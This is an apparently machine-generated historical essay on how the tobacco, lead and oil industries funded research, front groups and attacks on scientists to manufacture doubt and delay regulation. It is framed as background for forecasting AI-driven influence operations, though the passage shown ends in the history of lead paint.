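# What industry campaigns to shape science and regulation predict about AI-driven influence operations

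## What were these campaigns, and how do we know what happened inside them?

During the twentieth century, companies that sold tobacco, lead and fossil fuels faced growing evidence that their products did serious harm. Each industry paid to keep scientists, officials and the public unsure of that evidence, which delayed the rules and lawsuits that threatened its sales. These campaigns were *influence operations*, meaning organised efforts to change beliefs or decisions while hiding who is behind them or how they work. Historians know an unusual amount about these three because courts, insiders and journalists made the companies' own documents public. Those documents are also the best available guide to what such a campaign needs to work, and so to what might change once AI can supply some of it.

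### The three campaigns

The cigarette makers' campaign has the clearest beginning. By 1950 medical journals had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies and the public-relations man John W. Hill founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill had convinced them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use it to sow doubt. At first the companies feared smokers' lawsuits and government health warnings. From the 1970s, as evidence on second-hand smoke built up, they also feared smoking bans. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) recounts how a 1998 settlement with 46 US states dissolved the industry's research bodies and a 2006 court ruling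 barred the US companies from rebuilding them. These measures ended only the old form of the campaign. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* describes similar work since 2017 by the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International funded.

The lead campaign started earlier. Its organisers were the Lead Industries Association, a trade group, and the companies that made a lead additive for petrol. The additive went on sale in 1923, and its makers resisted limits on it for half a century. US regulators began forcing lead out of petrol in the 1970s, and a full ban on leaded road fuel took effect in 1996. The campaign also covered lead paint, which the US government banned in homes in 1978. By the early 2000s, Rhode Island was suing the paint makers. In the 1960s, the head of the association told a subcommittee on pollution that lead caused "no public health hazard in America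 today". By then, the association had suppressed research that suggested otherwise, according to *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021).

Oil companies did more of the unwelcome science themselves than the other two industries did. *Archiving the Anthropocene* (Hendlin and Oreskes, 2019) reports that research by Exxon and others between the 1960s and the 1980s showed that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. An internal Exxon memo of 1988 nevertheless recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Exxon, the American Petroleum Institute (the US oil industry's main trade association) and their allies later fought limits on carbon emissions, above all the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set targets for rich countries. That year, the petroleum institute tried to recruit the president of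 the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobby, as its chief executive. The campaign has no firm end date. Reporters published Exxon's records in 2015, and Inside Climate News' *Harvard Study Finds Exxon Misled Public about Climate Change* notes that their stories set off investigations by state attorneys general.

### How the papers came out

The largest archive began with a leak. In 1994 an anonymous insider copied a few thousand pages of confidential papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and a set of them reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz gave them to the university library. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's own history, the company sued to have them removed and lost because the court put the public's right to know first. Glantz puts the collection that went online at about 10,000 pages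 in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*.

Lawsuits increased those thousands of pages to millions. In *discovery*, a stage of a lawsuit, a party can be forced to hand over internal documents, which normally stay scattered among courtrooms and law offices. The 1998 tobacco settlements were unusual because they required the companies to publish theirs. Under the Minnesota settlement, the documents went into depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, that had to stay open to the public for ten years. The settlement with the 46 states also required the companies to post their documents online. State attorneys general gave 40 million pages to UCSF, whose archive opened in 2002, and the 2006 ruling extended the companies' duty to publish until 2021.

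The UCSF library now covers many more industries. Its director reported more than 26 million documents in December 2025, up from 18.4 million two years before (Tasker, in *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*). Most of the recent additions have little to do with cigarettes. Opioid makers account for more than 6 million documents, and the e-cigarette company Juul for 4.9 million. A settlement that the opioid maker Purdue Pharma and its owners proposed in 2025 would add over 30 million more (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *New Endo Documents Added; Juul Labs Collection reaches 4 million documents*, 2025). The newest collection, which UCSF (2026) announced in August 2026, contains 694 papers from a Midwestern shop chain that sold guns to illegal buyers. Their release was again a condition of settling a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota.

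ToxicDocs, the main collection on lead, began with a dispute over a book on industrial pollution by the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner. In 2004, another historian, hired by a group of companies, attacked the book in a 41-page report. A student, Merlin Chowkwanyun, suggested that Markowitz and Rosner put every source behind the disputed chapters online and let readers judge. This was sensible because Markowitz had also prepared a report for a court case over chemical exposure, so neither side was neutral. Chowkwanyun later expanded the site. Commercial software would have had to run continuously for nearly five years to make the scanned pages searchable, so he built a faster method on a university supercomputer.

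ToxicDocs held 20 million pages on lead, asbestos and four other substances when it opened in January 2018, according to Undark's *In ToxicDocs.org, a Treasure Trove of Industry Secrets*. Columbia News' *ToxicDocs Levels the Playing Field for Efforts to Prevent Toxic Exposures* gives 20 million *documents*, which looks like a mistake because Undark counted roughly half a million documents in those 20 million pages. The site's own description, in *Toxic Docs* (Chowkwanyun, Markowitz and Rosner, 2018), gives only "millions of pages".

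The record for oil is far thinner. UCSF's fossil-fuel archive opened in 2019 with just over 1,000 documents, which a private research group, the Climate Investigations Center, had spent two decades collecting (Tasker, in *UCSF Library Launches New Fossil Fuel Industry Documents Archive*). The Climate Files website keeps a numbered index of published Exxon and American Petroleum Institute papers, which reaches only number 46 by 1980. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared what the company wrote for different audiences using 187 documents, of which 32 were internal and some of those came from ExxonMobil itself.

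Public-records requests can also produce a collection of documents without a lawsuit, but only ones that a company sent to a government. In 2024 and 2025 a team of 46 European journalists gathered over 14,000 documents on the lobbying against a ban on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Most came from 184 such requests. Those documents are good evidence of what the industry told officials but poor evidence of its internal discussions.

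### How a rule is made

Much of what these companies feared was regulation by US agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Before proposing a rule, an agency gathers evidence of harm, often in a formal risk assessment, and on large questions it asks a panel of outside scientists to review the work. Then, in a procedure called *notice and comment*, it publishes the proposed rule with its reasons and invites responses from anyone, usually for a month or two. The agency must consider the responses and answer the significant ones before it issues the final rule. Opponents can then go to court, where judges mostly ask whether the agency followed the required steps and explained its decision reasonably, and seldom decide who was right about the science.

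A company can intervene at every stage. It can supply the studies that an agency will later weigh, or place its people on expert committees. Two employees of the Lead Industries Association, for example, sat on a national standards committee for toxic dusts and gases, where they pushed for looser limits on lead in workplace air. A company can also send criticism in bulk during the comment period, or use *astroturfing*, making an organised, paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion, for instance by arranging hundreds of letters from seemingly ordinary citizens.

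The EPA's assessment of second-hand smoke passed through most of these stages, although it was never a rule. Tobacco companies attacked the agency's choice of studies and its statistics. Bero writes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that some of the criticisms were valid, and the EPA revised the report, which its scientific advisers then approved. The volume of comments probably still delayed it, because the agency had to read them all in case some were right. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe pressure from outside the formal procedure, where the congressman Thomas Bliley helped to carry out a Philip Morris plan, "sand in the gears", that delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. The industry then sued, and in 1998 it won on procedural grounds. An appeals court threw out that judgment in 2002 because the assessment was not the kind of agency action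 a court could review.

Legg and colleagues also name Philip Morris as the driving force behind the Information Quality Act, a US law that lets outside parties challenge the science an agency relies on. Within five years, chemical, food and fossil-fuel companies were using it to dispute minor aspects of individual studies and so weaken conclusions that rested on many studies.

### Some terms

*Manufactured doubt* means deliberately creating apparent scientific uncertainty to delay action. "Doubt is our product," wrote a tobacco executive in a memo that the National Education Policy Center quotes. A sponsor can do this without publishing a single false result. In *selective sharing*, it publicises only the genuine, independently produced findings that suit it. A review that the American Plastics Council paid for found no toxicity in low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical in food cans, but critics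 later objected that it covered only a minority of the available studies. In *biased production*, the sponsor funds many studies and publishes only the ones that suit it. Philip Morris went further when its own experiments on nicotine addiction in rats gave unfavourable results. It ordered the lead scientist to close the laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish. In *specification search*, or p-hacking, an analyst tries many analyses of the same data and reports only the one that gives the wanted result.

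A *front group* is an organisation that looks independent but is funded or run by an interested party. Coca-Cola's Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, for instance, issued nutrition advice to doctors and dietitians under its own name. A tactic's *scarce input* is the resource that limits how far it can go, such as expert labour, credentials, money, access or secrecy. In the 1980s Philip Morris ran a secret "Whitecoat Project" to make smoking socially acceptable again. Its scarce input was scientists who seemed independent and were willing to take part.

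The later sections also use two newer terms. A *language model* is an AI system trained to produce text, such as the one behind a chatbot. An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as running a statistical analysis and then writing the paper. Both are directly relevant to expert work, which the companies had to hire people to do.

### What the surviving record leaves out

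Almost everything in these archives became public through lawsuits. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, searched the medical literature up to April 2011 and found 361 studies based on internal company documents. Of these, 325 (90%) concerned tobacco, only one concerned alcohol, and 97% relied on documents from litigation. Newer archives have changed this less than their size suggests. Dong and Gagnon (2025), in *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, found just 18 peer-reviewed papers that used the chemical industry's internal documents, 15 of them with material from lawsuits, and noted that scholars have yet to analyse many of the documents on ToxicDocs.

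This makes industries harder to compare. Legg and colleagues sorted corporate tactics into 19 kinds and found all 19 in the tobacco industry but only 10 in gambling. Gambling companies may use fewer tactics, or hardly anyone may have read their files. Legg and colleagues warn that a blank in their chart is not evidence that an industry didn't use the tactic.

Even a company that loses in court can withhold some documents. When a tobacco company claims legal privilege or a trade secret, the UCSF Industry Documents Library receives only an index entry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Bero describes how Brown & Williamson's lawyers screened scientific reports from affiliated companies so that privilege would protect them from discovery, and in 1986 its counsel advised that the parent company stop producing information helpful to plaintiffs in Canada, Germany and Brazil. Tobacco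 companies also destroyed documents. For that reason, *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a history based on about 1,000 surviving documents, describes its findings as probably "a conservative account".

The worst gaps concern companies that never went to court. If a firm hid a hazard well enough, nobody had grounds to sue, so no judge opened its files. Campaigns that collapsed early did little damage, and few lawyers or historians had reason to look for them. Because the successful cover-ups are missing, such operations seem rarer and easier to expose than they were. The tactics also seem more dependable than they were, since the early failures are missing too. The documents are therefore much stronger evidence of how a tactic worked and what it needed than of how often companies tried it or how often it succeeded.

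## How did tobacco companies keep the harm of smoking in dispute?

The tobacco papers begin when the case against cigarettes was already strong. Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes a head in 1900 and more than 3,000 by 1950, when lung cancer was killing more men than cancer of the prostate, colon or stomach. *Written Direct*, the historian Brandt's testimony for the US government against the cigarette makers, explains why doctors had taken so long to blame smoking. Surgeons had noticed that nearly all their lung-cancer patients smoked, but without a comparison group they couldn't rule out another shared cause. Two studies that began in 1948 supplied the comparison. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham, a heavy smoker who doubted the link, collected the smoking histories of 684 patients. In Britain, Richard Doll and Bradford Hill concluded from almost 650 patients that cigarettes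 were causing the disease. Late in 1953, Wynder and Graham reported that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice caused tumours.

### The plan of December 1953

That December the heads of all but one of the major US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to the 15th, while Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to the 14th. They hired John Hill's public-relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, which wrote on 24 December of "a serious problem of public relations". The firm advised them to say that more research was needed rather than deny the findings. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to deliver that message, and Hill & Knowlton ran it.

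A full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" announced the committee to the public on 4 January 1954. According to *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*, which reprints the text, it ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at 43 million Americans. The sponsors wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that eminent doctors had questioned the mouse experiments. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research under "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity", with advice from scientists who had no interest in the cigarette trade.

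Much of this was hard to refute, because some doctors did doubt the link and careful scientists avoid the word "proof". The promise of research probably helped the companies more than the doubts did, because it gave them a respectable reason to put off any conclusion while the research continued.

They chose Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist and former university president who thought cancer was mostly inherited. His deputy, Robert Hockett, came from the Sugar Research Foundation, which the sugar industry had created in 1943 to fund research that supported its position. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute of Dental Research's 1971 National Caries Program* suggests that Hockett was well placed to pass on what the sugar companies had learned. In 1954 the committee mailed a booklet of sceptical statements by scientists to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists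 and policymakers.

By about 1960 the industry had spent $3.7 million on the committee, which Time's *TOBACCO* described as "widely regarded as only a smokescreen". The committee could still be useful, because it gave reporters who wanted two sides to the story an official body to call for the second.

### Research on everything except the cigarette

The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, funded research in two ways. An advisory board of well-respected researchers reviewed proposals for ordinary grants. From 1966, the companies' lawyers directly controlled many other funding decisions. The lawyers picked these "special projects", helped to design them and decided how to publicise the results. According to Bero, the council spent at least $14.6 million on them between 1972 and 1991. In its proposed findings for the racketeering case, the US Department of Justice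 (2003) detailed the approval of the lawyers' recommendations company by company, from American Tobacco to Philip Morris.

The law firms Covington & Burling and Jacob & Medinger, which each had several tobacco clients, also funded research on genetic factors in lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets. These were real scientific questions, and researchers could answer them honestly without knowing how the answers would be used. Defence lawyers could cite any other cause of lung disease to a jury, and an uncertain result justified another grant. Researchers have since used mathematical models to show how a sponsor can mislead people using only true findings.

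In an April 1978 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Ernest Pepples, described how the council's purpose had changed. He wrote that it had begun as public relations. Later the companies needed quick replies to new findings, and the special projects helped them find doctors and scientists "who might serve as industry witnesses" in court or before legislators. The lawyers' involvement also gave the companies a claim to legal privilege.

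Meanwhile, the companies' own chemists were finding many reasons for concern. The journalist Richard Kluger quotes a November 1961 memo in which Philip Morris's research director reported at least traces of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. The memo is hard to reconcile with the companies' public position that the case against cigarettes was merely statistical. However, traces of a carcinogen don't prove that a product causes cancer, and the director thought smoke did more to promote tumours than to start them.

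"Doubt is our product," the best-known line in the archive, comes from a 1969 memo in which a Brown & Williamson executive proposed a publicity campaign. Five years earlier, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and cigarette packets already carried a warning. The executive described the general public as the customer and the evidence against cigarettes as the competition. Doubt, the executive argued, was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The company could not go further and call cigarettes healthy, the executive acknowledged, because it had no information to support that claim.

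Three years later Fred Panzer, a public-relations man at the Tobacco Institute, wrote to the institute's president that the industry had defended itself for nearly twenty years by "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch reproduces the passage from the 2006 racketeering judgment.

### The second campaign

Second-hand smoke was a different kind of threat because the companies could tell a smoker that the risk was a personal choice, but they couldn't say that to a barmaid or a smoker's child. In 1978 the pollsters at the Roper Organization advised the Tobacco Institute to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking did no harm. Philip Morris already had a laboratory that could have tested this, a German research institute it had bought in 1970. It had hired a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, to coordinate the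 work and report to its executives, who decided what to publish. They withheld findings that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but allowed the publication of a study that associated lung cancer with green tea.

In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published a large Japanese study that linked lung cancer in non-smoking women to their husbands' smoking. By February 1988 Philip Morris was proposing teams of scientists on several continents, directed by national coordinators and American lawyers. According to the notes of a London meeting, the scientists would review the literature or do new work "to keep the controversy alive".

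That year Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which also had two kinds of grant. Outside scientists reviewed the first kind, worth $11.2 million from 1989 to 1993, and 70% of those projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives chose the second kind, worth $4.0 million, and almost two-thirds of those projects studied tobacco smoke. Most of these measured how much smoke people were exposed to, not what it did to them, which suited the companies' claim that the amounts were too small to matter.

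Bero suggests that the centre's reviewed grants gave it credibility, while the projects chosen by executives produced material for hearings. Six of the centre's researchers testified to government bodies, and all of them supported the industry. One much-cited study concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean where people smoked moderately. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in that study. The Tobacco Institute had chosen where the same contractor took measurements for an earlier study.

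The companies' reply to Hirayama was more skillful. Their representatives argued that some of the "non-smoking" wives in such studies secretly smoked. Because smokers tend to marry smokers, those false answers would make a husband's smoke look more dangerous than it was. The objection was fair and testable, so the companies paid for a new study of Japanese couples to support it. Covington & Burling managed the project, and an industry scientist supervised the research. When the results appeared in 1995, the only author listed was Peter Lee, a British statistician and industry consultant. A note disclosed funding from tobacco companies but not the roles of the lawyers and the scientist.

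One of the original Japanese investigators, E. Yano, didn't know that Lee had published the study until other researchers discovered this in the industry's documents. Yano still had the data, and he reported that Lee had excluded results that didn't support the secret-smoker argument and that the full data changed the conclusion.

The companies also put opinion into the scientific literature by sponsoring symposia. Of 11 symposia on passive smoking published between 1965 and 1993, six had industry sponsors and none were peer reviewed, though several appeared as special issues of medical journals. Bero and colleagues compared the 297 symposium articles with 100 ordinary journal articles. They found that 46% of the symposium articles agreed with the industry's position, compared with 20% of the journal articles, and that only 22% disclosed their funding, compared with 60%.

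A second comparison covered 106 reviews of the evidence. Reviews by authors with tobacco ties had about 90 times the odds of concluding that passive smoking was harmless. The quality of a review's methods had no association with its conclusion, so a reader who checked only the methods would not have spotted the industry's influence.

### "Sound science" and raw data

In the early 1990s the public-relations firm APCO Associates used Philip Morris's money to set up a front group, The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC). According to Tobacco in Australia, it posed as a grassroots movement of people fed up with health scares. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* describes how the group called the research on second-hand smoke "junk science" and research that suited the industry "sound science". Because those labels didn't mention cigarettes, any company that wanted to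 fight an unwelcome finding could join in, and the public didn't have to trust a tobacco firm.

Philip Morris also wanted to change how scientific evidence was judged. It promoted standards of "good epidemiology" that would have discounted any relative risk below 2, meaning any increase smaller than a doubling of the risk of disease. The idea has some merit, since hidden differences between groups can more easily explain a small effect than a large one. But a major European study in 1998 found that marriage to a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%, a relative risk of 1.16. Under the proposed standard, regulators would have had to ignore such a result no matter how many studies repeated it.

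The companies also pressed for access to other researchers' raw data. A critic with the data can rerun a study, change the assumptions or drop inconvenient cases, and announce a different result. Philip Morris worked through third parties to promote a US data-access law, and in 1998 Congress passed the Shelby Amendment, which opened data from federally funded research to freedom-of-information requests. In Britain, the University of Stirling received requests on the company's behalf in 2009 and 2011 for research behind the government's policies on cigarette packaging and shop displays.

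Scientists also have good reasons to ask each other for data. Yano could correct Lee's paper only because he had kept his own data. The American law was one-sided because it covered federally funded research but not the companies' own.

### The Institute of Medicine's report

By 1999 the tobacco companies expected regulation and wanted to influence its terms. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked the Institute of Medicine, a prestigious body that advises the government, how to judge tobacco products that might be less harmful. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the ... Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) reconstructs what happened from about 1,000 industry documents and 80 files from the institute.

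Philip Morris's law firm first telephoned the study director to learn where outsiders could take part. The company also hired the lobbyist Jim Tozzi, a former White House budget official. His firm suggested that Philip Morris either approach the committee directly or work with a famous scientific organisation to create a parallel panel, which would later introduce the company's people to the committee. Philip Morris chose to write to the committee, pointing out that its 12 members seemed to know little about how cigarettes worked and offering its own experts.

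The institute invited three companies to present their research and then sent the industry 12 written questions. Lawyers and executives reviewed what Philip Morris's scientists planned to say. One of the scientists cited a paper by Peter Lee that concluded that low-tar cigarettes greatly reduced lung cancer. The committee asked to see the paper, but the company declined because a journal's reviewers might require changes. The *British Medical Journal* rejected the paper. A Reynolds vice-president then reviewed it favourably for another journal, whose editor was a paid consultant to R. J. Reynolds, and that journal published it in 2001.

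Shortly before the committee reported, Philip Morris invited nine committee members to apply for grants from a new research programme. The programme was structured similarly to the Center for Indoor Air Research, which the 1998 settlement had closed, and three of the programme's six advisers had worked with the centre. One committee member wanted to apply, but the president of his medical school stopped him.

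The report, published in February 2001, pleased Philip Morris. One vice-president thought its principles "appear to track so well with our position". The committee had agreed, for example, that companies could go on changing ordinary cigarettes without approval if they certified that the changes added no risk. But it rejected the companies' suggestion that there might be a safe level of smoking, and it wanted stricter tests before sale than Philip Morris had proposed. Tan and colleagues accept that the documents can't show cause and effect, and that the committee might have reached the same conclusions on its own. The committee also heard an opposing view. The companies' submissions were public, so John Slade, a doctor who specialised in addiction, obtained them and sent the committee a point-by-point rebuttal.

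### The attacks on Stanton Glantz

The companies sometimes attacked scientists rather than their research. The best-documented case is Stanton Glantz, the UCSF professor who later received the leaked Brown & Williamson papers. Glantz co-wrote the main account, *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009), so he is not a neutral witness, but the paper is based on about 500 industry documents, including many invoices.

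In May 1990 Glantz and William Parmley estimated that second-hand smoke killed about 53,000 American non-smokers a year, 37,000 of them through heart disease. After the *New York Times* covered the estimate, several scientists wrote to the paper to complain, without mentioning that they belonged to the Tobacco Institute's secret "Scientific Witness Program". The journal *Circulation* published the work in 1991 and printed three letters criticizing it. The industry had generated all three, but only one disclosed the industry's role.

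Invoices show what consultants charged for this criticism. One charged $3,825 for a response to the *Circulation* paper, at $225 an hour. Another faxed three drafts of a letter to Covington & Burling for suggestions and received $3,867 for it, though the journal rejected it. Peter Lee charged between $750 and $4,000 for each piece. The statistician Nathan Mantel, who billed Philip Morris $135,065 in 1991 for work on second-hand smoke, offered to write a reply for about $60,000, but the company declined because of the cost.

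The industry then attacked Glantz's funding. In 1994 the National Cancer Institute gave him a three-year grant of $598,686 to study tobacco policy, including whether the industry's campaign donations affected how state legislators voted. Philip Morris drew up an "Action Plan: Scientists" that named only one researcher, Glantz. The plan was to embarrass scientists with advertisements, write to their deans, and ask friendly members of Congress to question their grants. "Credible third parties" would do most of this, because the company saw a danger in "raising tobacco's profile on Capitol Hill". Landman and Glantz match the plan's items to later events, and most of the matches are persuasive. But some of the letters they list date from 1991, so part of the plan described what the industry was already doing.

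In March 1995 a group calling itself the 130/10 Club, "a group of citizens who chip in $10 a month", ran an advertisement in the *Washington Times* that attacked Glantz's grant and asked readers to post the advertisement to their representatives. The president of the American Smokers Alliance was behind it, and his organisation had received at least $35,000 and a list of 10,000 names from Philip Morris. That July a public-television programme that had received $630,000 from Philip Morris over three years spent a whole episode on the grant. In August the House of Representatives passed a spending bill, and the accompanying report included an instruction to stop Glantz's funding. Someone at Philip Morris then asked in an internal memo who was "the industry's horse in the Senate".

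Glantz had found out two days before the vote, through a staff member whose sister was an intern for a member of the subcommittee. He alerted colleagues, and the story reached the newspapers. The American Cancer Society pressured the subcommittee's chairman in his home district, and 29 prominent doctors and academics signed an advertisement defending Glantz. In April 1996 the cancer institute dropped the part of the project about campaign donations but let him spend the money on the rest. The American Cancer Society paid $74,000 for that part, so the research went ahead.

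The last attack was a lawsuit. In 1994 Glantz and Lisa Smith found that smoking bans did not reduce restaurants' revenue, which undercut the companies' main argument to restaurant owners. The National Smokers Alliance, which a public-relations firm had created for Philip Morris, paid an economist $10,000 in 1997 to criticise the study and presented the critique at a press conference. The editor of the journal that had published the study sent the critique to reviewers, then dismissed it in print as "scientifically inadmissible manipulations of data". Meanwhile, the alliance's president was recruiting members for a new group, Californians for Scientific Integrity, with the promise that they wouldn't have to write letters, attend meetings or pay anything.

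In July 1997 the group sued the University of California, alleging that Glantz had misrepresented his data at taxpayers' expense. A judge dismissed the case in November, and the group's appeals failed. By then university staff had spent a lot of time on depositions, court filings and demands for documents. A smaller institution might not have been willing to spend that time defending a scientist.

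## How did the lead industry control what was known about lead?

For about forty years, the makers of leaded petrol funded nearly all American research on lead, so few outsiders had findings for them to dispute. The cigarette companies, by contrast, had to argue with thousands of doctors and statisticians they did not pay.

### The deaths of 1924

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop "knock", the premature ignition of fuel, in its more powerful engines. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead prevented it. General Motors and its partners sold the additive through a new company, the Ethyl Corporation, and kept the word "lead" out of the name and the advertising.

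US Surgeon General Hugh Cumming asked about the danger before the first sale. Midgley replied in December 1922 that the question had received "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Cumming's Public Health Service could have run its own experiments, but the director of the relevant division objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry's data instead.

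General Motors knew that few people would trust a private study, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust from leaded gasoline on animals. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), traced the contract through government files. The 1923 version left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 General Motors gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and about two months later the Ethyl Corporation gained the right to approve them. The bureau's staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" in their letters to each other, in case one reached a newspaper.

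Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 men who processed tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". The *New York Times* later uncovered more than 300 poisonings at a DuPont plant, which workers called "the House of the Butterflies" after the insects they hallucinated.

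The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal tests had shown no danger to the public. The dean of Harvard Medical School and other critics replied that it had tested too few animals for too short a time. New York City and several states banned leaded petrol anyway. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a consultant to Ethyl, then defended the bureau's findings in the *American Journal of Public Health*. The editorial was unsigned, so readers had no way of knowing about his connection to the company.

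### One day in Washington

Cumming called industry, labour and public-health experts to a conference on 20 May 1925. The companies blamed the deaths on careless workers and described the additive as essential to industrial progress. Frank Howard of Ethyl called it an "apparent gift of God". Alice Hamilton, a top authority on lead, accepted that a company could control conditions in a factory, but asked "how are you going to control the whole country?" Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly every car would run on leaded petrol before anyone noticed.

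Henderson and Hamilton wanted the makers to prove the additive safe before selling it. But most of the public-health officials present thought it unfair to ban a useful product without firm evidence of harm, and the critics had almost no data on how exhaust affected people in the street.

The conference also neglected the alternatives. Cumming had planned to spend two or three days on the subject, but the meeting ended in under seven hours. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter for the European Environment Agency, the historian Bill Kovarik describes how Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on petrol blended with 30% alcohol and praised the fuel there. By April 1925, Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, were calling tetraethyl lead "the only material available". Alcohol did have a serious drawback, as Midgley had estimated that making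 it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of seven scientists investigated. In seven months they examined 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers, and found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if regulations controlled its use. They also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to ask Congress to fund continuing the research. Several members thought their own study "half baked", according to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*. The Public Health Service did not continue the research, and instead took the advice of Ethyl's scientific consultant, Robert Kehoe, that the industry should pay for any further studies.

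Sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926. Ten years later the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising the fuel, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe".

### Kehoe's argument

Kehoe was a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati when Kettering hired him in 1924 to investigate the poisonings. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors then gave $130,000 to found the Kettering Laboratory at the university, with Kehoe as director. The university paid one dollar a year of his salary and the lead industry paid the rest, according to Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe told the university's president that the laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safe limits for lead.

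Kehoe's case for leaded petrol started from the claim that lead in the human body is natural. He had found lead in the excreta of factory workers who did not handle the additive. Critics pointed out that these men worked in the same contaminated plant, so Kehoe looked for a cleaner comparison in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead there too, and concluded that everyone carries some. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) points out that Kehoe had measured the lead in their dishes and dismissed it.

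If lead is natural, the body presumably tolerates some of it, and Kehoe set out to find how much. He gave volunteers measured doses and found that they eventually excreted as much as they took in. He derived thresholds from such work. He considered air safe up to about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, and found no poisoning in young children with less than 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. By the early 1990s US health officials worried about children with roughly an eighth of that blood level. Kehoe's figure was so high because he counted only patients with recognisable symptoms, so his method could not detect milder damage at lower levels.

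Kehoe had already told the conference that Ethyl would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone could show "an actual hazard" to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a valuable product "on the basis of opinion".

This placed the burden of proof on the critics and left the public to bear the risk. Nriagu, drawing on work by Alan Loeb, explains why Ethyl could hardly lose. If the additive was harmless, the rule led to the right decision. If it was harmful, proof would take many years, and Ethyl would go on selling it in the meantime.

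The rule has some merit. Nobody can prove that a substance is completely harmless, as a defender of leaded petrol argued in 1975, and a government that demanded such proof would have to ban almost everything. Kehoe's version was so lopsided because the industry had a monopoly on research. Critics had to produce expensive evidence, and the companies that would lose by it controlled most of the money. Kehoe could truthfully say that nobody had shown harm to the public, but few people without a stake in the answer had been funded to look for it.

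The companies also failed to keep Kehoe's promise. When the EPA ordered them in 1973 to reduce the lead in petrol, Ethyl and DuPont sued. Herbert Needleman, a doctor who advised the agency, later recalled asking a DuPont employee at dinner why the company hadn't developed a safer additive. The employee said DuPont's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so the company would not spend $100 million on research. This is one man's memory of a conversation over a good deal of wine, but it fits the lawsuit better than the promise does.

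By the early 1970s, American cars were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year. The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young children had toxic exposures from leaded petrol between 1927 and 1987. The early warnings had been forgotten, and according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, none of the lawyers in the 1974 litigation knew that experts had argued for a national ban in the 1920s.

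### Lead paint

Lead paint makers never had the same control over the evidence, because doctors could see the victims. In 1892 an Australian doctor linked the poisoning of ten children to the paint on verandas and window frames. In 1914 American doctors described a child who had died after chewing the paint off a crib. *Round and Round It Goes* recounts that by 1934 nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had banned or restricted lead paint, though many of these laws were meant to protect painters.

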